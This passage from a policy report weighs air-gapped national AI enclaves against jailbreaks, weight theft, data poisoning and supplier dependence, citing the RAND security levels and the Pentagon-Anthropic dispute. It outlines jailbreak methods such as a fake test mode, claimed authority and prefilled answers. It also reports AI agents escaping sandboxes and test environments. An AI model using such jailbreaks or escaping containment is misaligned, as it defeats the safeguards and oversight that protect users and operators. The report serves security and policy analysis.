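Their explanation is less convincing. They attribute the gaps to immature filters and controls around Apertus rather than to the model itself. But both versions used the same lookup software, so the cause of the difference must have come with the model, either in its training or, for GPT-5, in protections that OpenAI runs on its servers. Better filters might still fix the problem. Apertus's makers leave protection against jailbreaks to whoever deploys the model, so an agency that copied only the weights into an enclave would have to supply its own.

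For an enclave, the wrong answers may matter more than the jailbreaks, because agencies that want to keep secrets out of a model's weights would rely on a lookup system much like the one tested. When the testers asked what the World Bank had approved for three African countries, the Apertus version attributed Comoros's $5.4 million to Madagascar and Mozambique's $125 million to Comoros. The figures were real and came from the right documents, so an analyst in a hurry could easily miss the mistake, which would be serious in a report on three armies' missile stocks.

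### Near-frontier models under attack

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that studies AI safety, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in the spring of 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then tried three simple attacks: pretending that the model was in an unrestricted test mode, claiming special authority for the user, and writing the opening of the model's answer for it. Each attack worked at least 98% of the time in every area, and the jailbroken model was nearly as capable as before.

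The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek had either not noticed this public flaw or not managed to fix it.

A model that refuses direct requests can therefore look much safer than it is. In November, FAR.AI found the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, and on up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

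Some leading American models do little better. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four of them by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The team broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, used software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts.

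| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's software, and an expert would probably find more weaknesses. The comparison included no national models, but the result for Grok is somewhat relevant to enclaves because users of the Pentagon's Maven system have a version of Grok. Nobody has said publicly which version that is or what extra filters it has.

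### Which causes can these tests separate?

People who worry about national models point to several possible causes of weak safeguards: small budgets, less commercial pressure, poor coverage of languages other than English, open weights, and isolation. The tests separate out the effect of language fairly well and provide partial evidence on budgets and open weights, but almost none on commercial pressure or isolation. The clearest evidence is for another cause, further training on local data, which is the subject of the Thai and Nordic comparison.

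**Language.** Government testers from Singapore, Japan, Britain and elsewhere gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same requests in ten languages. Native speakers judged whether the answers were acceptable. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The testers ran most tests once and had few judges per language, so small differences between languages may be noise.

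An effect of that size couldn't by itself explain the gap between Llama and its Nordic version. But the ten languages didn't include Arabic, and nobody has published a comparable test for the spoken dialects that Israel's Unit 8200 wanted its model to learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and that it is unclear whether failures in other languages come from the model or from the filters around it. That may make it hard to know what to fix, which would matter to an enclave that receives the weights without the filters.

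Grok and Gemini come from some of the richest companies in the world, so money doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Money may still be necessary, because FAR.AI attributes the two strongest models' safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. A national developer with one small team would struggle to match that investment, although many of the methods are public.

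Open weights don't by themselves make a model easy to jailbreak. Llama 3, an open-weight model, resisted jailbreaks best in the 2024 comparison, while testers jailbroke Grok 4.5, a closed model, for $58. FAR.AI also attacked DeepSeek through the company's own online service, where DeepSeek could have added filters. Open weights do make a model much harder to fix, since DeepSeek can't correct downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing.

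The effect of commercial pressure is harder to assess, because none of these studies compares developers that differ only in how much of it they face. A company whose customers complain has a reason to fix its model, and a public laboratory may have less of one, but Google and xAI face plenty of competition. We also can't tell from the results whether an isolated team would do better or worse, because every model tested was available to outsiders.

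### How far behind are the followers?

If a model trails the leaders, outsiders may already have found many of its likely faults in more advanced models. How much this helps depends on the length of the lag, which can be measured in several ways.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from when a closed model on public sale first reached an open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights were released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives averages based on data from the research group Epoch AI and from METR. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects, using some questions that were never public. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, measure only skill at cyberattacks.

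| Source | Model and subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, general ability | 175 days |
| Mozilla | Open models on average, general ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Leading open models, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

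Some of the spread comes from the choice of questions. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI also found it close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public mathematics competition, where V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can choose tests that suit their models, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival to American models, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

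These are the best open models, and most national projects are further behind. A state that adapts an open model starts with that model's lag and adds the time its own training takes. In an enclave, approval can add months or years more. A model could easily be more than a year old by the time analysts use it.

### Does a follower need less scrutiny?

There is less reason to worry about developers that trail the leaders if they can learn from the leaders' mistakes, but this requires the mistakes to become public in time. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. Suppose outsiders publish a fault three months after a leading model comes out. A developer eight months behind would have five months to check its own model for the fault before release, but one 64 days behind would have released its model about a month before the fault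 was published.

Followers' models seem to have many of the same faults as the leaders' models. In August The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test environment, as American models had. The leaders' incident reports are therefore useful to followers. But DeepSeek's unrepaired jailbreak shows that a developer may fail to use such information even when it is free and concerns the developer's own product.

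A new model can add danger even when better ones already exist, if the better ones are harder to misuse. A leading company may put strong safeguards around a dangerous ability, or restrict who can have the model, and a follower may then release the same ability with neither. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to it. Anyone could download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November. On 8 December, UK AISI reported that Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks that AISI had built for testing attacks.

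An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so a less advanced model with weak safeguards may pose a greater risk of misuse by strangers than a leading model with strong ones.

Moonshot had tried to limit this danger. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This precaution suits open-weight models because a jailbreak can get past a refusal but can't bring out a skill the model never learned, though someone with the right data could still teach it. Moonshot's decision is also good evidence that a follower will sometimes give up performance for safety without a law forcing it to.

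However, the reduction was small compared with the progress Moonshot had made since Kimi K3, which had scored 33% on the same test. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a similar test, on which K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. If the two tests are comparable, Kimi was better at hacking in October, even after the cuts, than the top American models had been on average in July. One reason may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later training, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the new model probably kept whatever the base had already learned about hacking.

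Moonshot announced these cuts about eleven days before it released the weights, and outsiders could not check their effect until the model was public. A state could likewise remove dangerous material from an enclave's model, such as biology that its analysts don't need, but only people with access to the model could test how well the removal had worked.

Outsiders can misuse a model kept inside an enclave only if someone steals its weights. The danger from an agent that exceeds its instructions depends on what it can do and which machines it can reach, and it doesn't shrink when a rival company releases a better model.

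An agency with an older model gains information because outsiders have had longer to attack that model or similar ones. Its staff could begin by trying every published jailbreak and incident scenario on their own copy. Testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro against the one that mattered would have taken them about 15 minutes.

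## How much security does isolation buy?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without most of its protections. Account bans, filters and monitors run on the maker's servers, so they don't cover the stolen copy, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The maker can't recall the stolen copy or fix faults in it.

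Security is part of safety because someone who stole a model would not face the monitoring and classifiers that OpenAI strengthened after UK AISI's biology tests. Preventing one theft could therefore do more for safety than many rounds of testing, and this is the best argument for enclaves. But it depends on how likely the theft was and whether isolation would have stopped it.

### Five levels of protection

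For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the strongest attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How isolated the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary access controls |
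| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | On servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff reach them only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

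Only the highest security level, SL5, includes complete isolation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. RAND also believed that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

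Governments have an advantage in reaching SL5, because it requires the same level of protection as top secret compartmented intelligence, which they already protect in SCIFs. They can also investigate their staff more deeply than a company can, and prosecute those who remove secrets.

Isolation is also less of a burden for an agency than for a company, because an agency's users are already behind the air gap. Companies have to be online to sell their models, and in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5.

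Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft of a standard, is designed for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts a company's whole development network behind an air gap and keeps the most sensitive weights in an inner zone. Only code that staff have tested and signed can run in the inner zone, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

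The speed limit on outgoing data is simple and could be very effective. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send out 2 terabytes of model weights in about 27 minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, this would take about 230 days, but the connection could still carry roughly 17,000 words of text each second, as much as 4,000 people could read. The limit works because a model is so much larger than its answers. It does not protect a secret that fits into a few lines of code, such as a better training method. Some of RAND's experts called the limit incredibly useful, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

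The inner zone would make some safety research harder. Interpretability researchers often write a line of code, look at the result and then write another. The draft bans interactive coding beside the weights, so each experiment would need to be tested and signed before it ran. Researchers could develop their methods on less sensitive models outside the zone, but they would still have to follow this process to study the model inside it.

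### Where companies and enclaves stand

Companies were well below SL5 at the last public estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. That August, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) quoted Google's documentation, which described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after April 2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including limits on outbound traffic, though Anthropic enforced those limits on its network rather than in hardware. Outsiders made the two estimates that cover the leading companies as a group, and companies publish too little for anyone to check them properly.

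If the estimates are right, a leading company could probably stop a criminal gang but not a capable state. An enclave should do better, but it doesn't automatically reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues intend their full standard to build on the Pentagon's IL6 rules, so a network that meets IL6 would still need further protection. An air gap is also only one of the eight independent layers of security that RAND calls for at SL5.

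### What an air gap blocks

An attacker on another continent can't connect to a machine that has no network link, however many flaws its software has. The attacker has to recruit someone, plant a device or tamper with a delivery. Each of these takes longer than a remote attack and can get somebody arrested. A thief also has to get terabytes of data past officials who check everything that leaves.

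Sabotage is a separate danger. A saboteur tries to change a model or its training data so that the model performs badly or misbehaves at a chosen moment. Thiergart argues that a rival state with equally good models and no reason to steal one might still sabotage the other side's model to gain time. A model in a weapons laboratory that gave slightly wrong answers about ageing plutonium could do harm for years.

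An air gap stops a remote saboteur from logging in and editing the weights. But it protects less against sabotage than against theft, because a saboteur only has to get something in, and enclaves import models, tools and intelligence reports all the time. A data diode that only lets data in is an excellent defence against remote theft, since a thief has to get something out, but it will also let in a poisoned file.

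The air gap also limits the harm the model can do to others. An agent on an isolated network can't attack a company on the internet, whether it has misunderstood its instructions, read a malicious document or developed aims of its own.

### The thefts and intrusions of 2025 and 2026

The table lists four security failures at ordinary AI companies. AI Frontiers describes the one at xAI, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes those from March and April 2026.

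| Company and date | What outsiders could reach | Would an air gap around the models have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, July 2025 | At least 52 internal models, after a US government employee leaked access by accident | Yes, because the leaked access would not have worked from outside |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | The source code of Claude Code and early information about Mythos Preview, both exposed by mistake | Probably not, because neither leak came from the machines that hold the weights |
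| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos Preview itself, through a contractor's access | Yes, but it would also have shut out the legitimate users |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Sales, personnel and IT systems | No |

The April intruders belonged to a private online forum. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release and kept using it, though not for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

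Cathedral, a security start-up, carried out the October intrusion as a test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through ordinary business software from other suppliers and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was.

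An air gap around the weights would have made no difference, because the agents never reached them. Whatever separates Anthropic's weights from its sales software held this time. That is weak evidence that a company can protect weights without isolating itself completely, since Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and a foreign intelligence service would have kept going.

The internal messages may be more worrying than the salaries. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a short chat or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of those ideas. A national enclave has an advantage over a company that isolates only its weights, because the enclave's staff must also keep messages about secret work on the isolated network.

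None of these four events was a theft of weights. That is only slightly reassuring, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Would an air gap have contained the agents?

The AI agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 all did so over the internet, so a true air gap would have stopped those attacks. But in most of the cases with a public explanation, somebody believed the agents were already isolated.

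OpenAI's sandboxed agents got out through their shared software store. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left their test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Physically disconnecting the machines from the internet would have protected the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered, despite the misunderstanding. The UK AI Security Institute had allowed its agents to use the internet, so an air gap would have prevented that incident only if the institute had chosen a different kind of test.

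An air gap would not have stopped the agents from passing messages, scanning the network or crashing the software store on OpenAI's own machines. An enclave needs a software store too. If software enters the store through a data diode, agents can't use the store to get out, but they can still use it to leave messages or interfere with one another's work.

The damage an AI agent can do behind an air gap depends on how many people and systems share its isolated environment. On a single disconnected computer, it can spoil its own experiment. A military network may connect thousands of people and the systems they use to plan operations, and an agent acting out of control there could do more harm than one that broke into a company's website.

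These incidents are also a weaker argument for national enclaves than they look, because the dangerous activity was testing. Any company can test a model on disconnected machines without clearances, secrecy laws or a ban on publishing. It could still invite outside evaluators and describe what it found.

Isolation may matter more if models become much more capable and try to escape. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a new kind of disloyal insider. Their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat, though they expect defences against states to help. Thiergart thinks no system could indefinitely contain a model far more intelligent than people, but that strong containment could give people time to find a better solution.

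### How attackers get across

**Sabotage from outside.** The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably came in on a removable drive. While the centrifuges failed, Stuxnet showed the operators normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. Because its purpose was sabotage, it could succeed without sending anything back out.

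Attackers could sabotage an AI model through its training data. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned training examples. In 2024, other researchers built models with backdoors that safety tests did not reveal. An adversary who expects an intelligence agency to intercept its messages could plant poisoned examples in them, and the agency itself would bring those examples into the enclave.

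Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has checked it, with people reviewing at least some of what the software flags. They concede that existing detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. People can't check all the data themselves either. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read Unit 8200's 100 billion words.

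The air gap does hinder this kind of saboteur, who can't see whether the poison worked or try again with a better version. To set off a hidden trigger, the saboteur would have to get it into another document and hope someone gave that document to the model.

**Insiders.** In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network, and WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year. An internal CIA review estimated that he took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, which could hold several leading models. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced that it had the material. Like an AI enclave, the CIA network had cleared staff and no internet connection, so this is probably the most relevant precedent for a theft of weights.

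An air gap makes theft harder for an insider. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. US prosecutors say the engineer uploaded files to a personal cloud account, which would not have worked from an isolated machine. But someone who can attach a drive doesn't need a network, so the draft SL5 standard also requires two authorised people to be present in the most secure areas.

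Having fewer insiders also improves security. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others thought so low a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. A strict limit would leave little room for outside evaluators, each of whom could leak the weights.

**Imported hardware and software.** Few countries could build an enclave without foreign chips, and every enclave runs some software that outsiders wrote. An attacker who altered a chip in the factory could bypass every other defence. Even untampered chips have weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor to protect a model in use, and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. Fixing these weaknesses takes years of work with the manufacturers.

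Approval delays hold up security patches as well as research tools. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time from finding a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A patch that took seven months to approve could have arrived before the typical attack in 2022, but would now arrive months after it. An outsider can't reach the flaw across the air gap, but a disloyal employee, an infected file or a misbehaving agent can.

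**Stronger attackers.** A model in an enclave may also face more determined attackers than it would at a company. Even the most capable states reserve their best methods for a few targets, and an enclave could become one of them because it may hold state secrets as well as the weights. Moving a model into an enclave could therefore both improve its defences and attract a more serious attack. Nobody has published evidence on which effect is larger.

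### Isolation protects only the copies inside

RAND warns that weights remain easy to steal if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. This greatly reduces the security that isolation gives a commercial model. Los Alamos keeps its copy of o3 behind an air gap, but OpenAI has its own copies, and a thief would presumably target whichever was easiest to reach. The air gap protects the laboratory's data and the scientists' questions much more than it protects o3.

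Delivering a model to an enclave also creates another copy that could be stolen. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked irretrievably. Meta's model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers. Mistral's leaked in 2024, and the company blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A weapons laboratory would protect its copy much better, but the supplier has to trust it to do so.

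The original version of an open-weight model such as NVIDIA's Nemotron needs no protection, because anyone can download it. A version that an agency has fine-tuned on secret reports does need protection, because it may have memorised some of them. A model that an agency trains from scratch gets the full benefit of isolation, because every copy is inside the enclave. But outsiders also know least about this kind of model, so the agency gets the least help finding the model's faults.

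A government that fears the theft of commercial models therefore has to improve security at the companies as well. AI Frontiers suggests that the government share intelligence about attackers' methods, stage mock attacks as strong as a hostile state's, and help companies install SL5 protections. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal by the RAND study's researchers for a rapid national effort to reach SL5. Companies could adopt SL4 measures sooner, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, and still sell their models online and let outsiders test them.

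## Who gains control when a state isolates its model?

Governments also build enclaves to gain control. A state that relies on somebody else's model may fear that a foreign government will cut off access, the developer will forbid certain uses, a rival state will copy the model, or the model will do something nobody asked for. An air gap helps much more with some of these fears than others.

| What the state wants control over | What gives it control | What an air gap adds |
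|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers | Holding the weights, and hardware to run them | Very little |
| The company that made the model | Holding the weights, and a way to replace them | The company can't see or change the copy in use, but still shapes the next version |
| Rival states | Keeping the weights and research secret | A lot |
| The model itself | Knowing how it behaves, and being able to stop it | It can reach fewer systems, but fewer people can check it |

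### The June 2026 export directive

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had more safeguards and was on public sale, while Mythos went only to selected organisations. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

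Officials worried about a possible jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 for restricted cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written reasons.

Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. Many people reach a model through other companies' software or through automated agents, so checking nationality at the login page would not have been enough. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig dates this to the day of the order. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, dates it to the day after. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

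On 26 June Anthropic said the government had let it release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

Allies had no say in these decisions. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. At the G7 there were attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. The scheme would protect members from some surprises, but Washington would presumably still decide who counted as trusted. Chatham House expected the talks to heighten fears of a gap between countries with access and countries without. It also argued that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence, and so doesn't make the United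 States better prepared for an AI-related crisis.

### Would a local copy have helped?

The June order is the best argument so far for sovereign control. A ministry that had built Fable 5 into its cyber defences would have lost access to it without warning or recourse, through no fault of its own.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey responded in August with a white paper, summarised in the university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They think Britain cannot build a frontier model that competes with American and Chinese ones. They propose running frontier models on local machines instead, as protection against a "foreign kill switch". They also want the government to put the loss of AI access on the national risk register, and to negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.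 They think Britain should invest in AI only what a mid-sized country can afford, mainly in skilled people.

Woodward and Rogoyski's last recommendation is to keep funding ordinary cybersecurity. The AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. They therefore argue that a pound spent fixing these problems in critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent training an advanced model.

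A local copy would probably have survived an order like the one in June. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) accepted that the company has no kill switch for its deployed models. If Britain held a copy in the same way, Anthropic couldn't switch it off, even if the US government ordered it to.

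But Britain would first need the weights, and Washington could refuse to let Anthropic export them. Britain would also need new versions, since a copy of Mythos 5 delivered in June would have been out of date by September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Running a model locally is still worthwhile because a country that was cut off would fall behind gradually instead of losing the model at once, which would give it time to find a replacement.

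Open-weight models are easier to get, though Woodward and Rogoyski doubt they are a complete answer. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' access to Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply and their fallback. It couldn't recall copies they had already downloaded, but it could press them to stop using those copies.

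None of this requires an air gap. Britain would get its independence from holding the weights, and it could run them on an ordinary government network where the UK AI Security Institute and outside researchers could test them. Anthropic might insist on an air gap before handing over the weights because they are so valuable, and the model would then get less scrutiny.

Woodward and Rogoyski also warn Washington that unexplained limits on AI could lead allies to build their own models, an expensive duplication that has already happened with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou. With AI, the expense would recur more often, because a country would have to replace its frontier model almost every year to keep up, while a navigation satellite works for many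 years.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also want independence from a company in its own country. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person involved.

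In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The following January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

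On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* replied that he had no legal power to impose this ban, and the California court later agreed. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had justified it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

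The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length from the second decision.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Largely for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once it is deployed, and there was no good reason to think it would sabotage a new version | Yes, through the way it trains each new version |
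| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

One label is therefore void and the other remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, later than planned because so many systems contained it, according to a BBC report relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

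The case shows that a state still depends on its supplier for new versions of a model, however well it seals its network. The Pentagon already had about as much control as an air gap can provide, since Anthropic could not see its prompts or change the deployed model. Michael nevertheless told the California court on 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted this claim and discussed only the danger of a doctored update. The appeals court accepted that danger, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

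This worry is reasonable in principle. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude mostly by giving it prompts, which could easily miss a backdoor. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, calling the model "a fundamental black box". But every supplier's model is a black box in this sense, as the government conceded in California. Moving to OpenAI and Google changed which companies the Pentagon has to trust. To avoid trusting any supplier, it would have to train its own models.

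### Safety limit or private veto?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Officials told Axios that the military can't argue over individual uses with a company before or after the fact (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*). Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception, which would be hopeless in a battle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

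Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and says Anthropic never objected to any particular operation. The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Anthropic denies raising concerns. Amodei gives quite different reasons for the two limits.

Amodei argues that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets on their own. He doesn't rule out autonomous weapons permanently, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making models more reliable, but it did not accept. The company that built and tested a model is well placed to make this technical judgement. Deleting the limit on autonomous weapons from a contract doesn't make Claude more reliable, so it reduces safety unless somebody equally well informed takes over the judgement. Inside an enclave, that would have to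 be the customer's own testers.

Amodei argues that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He may well be right, but Congress and the courts should decide what the government may lawfully do to its citizens, so the Pentagon's objection to a company making that decision is stronger here. However, "any lawful use" on a secret network means any use that the government's own lawyers consider lawful, and hardly anyone outside would know enough to challenge them.

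Neither limit gave much practical protection inside the enclave, because both were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. In February, Axios quoted one source who doubted that Anthropic could see enough to know how the Pentagon used its model, and another who insisted that it could. The California court's findings support the first source.

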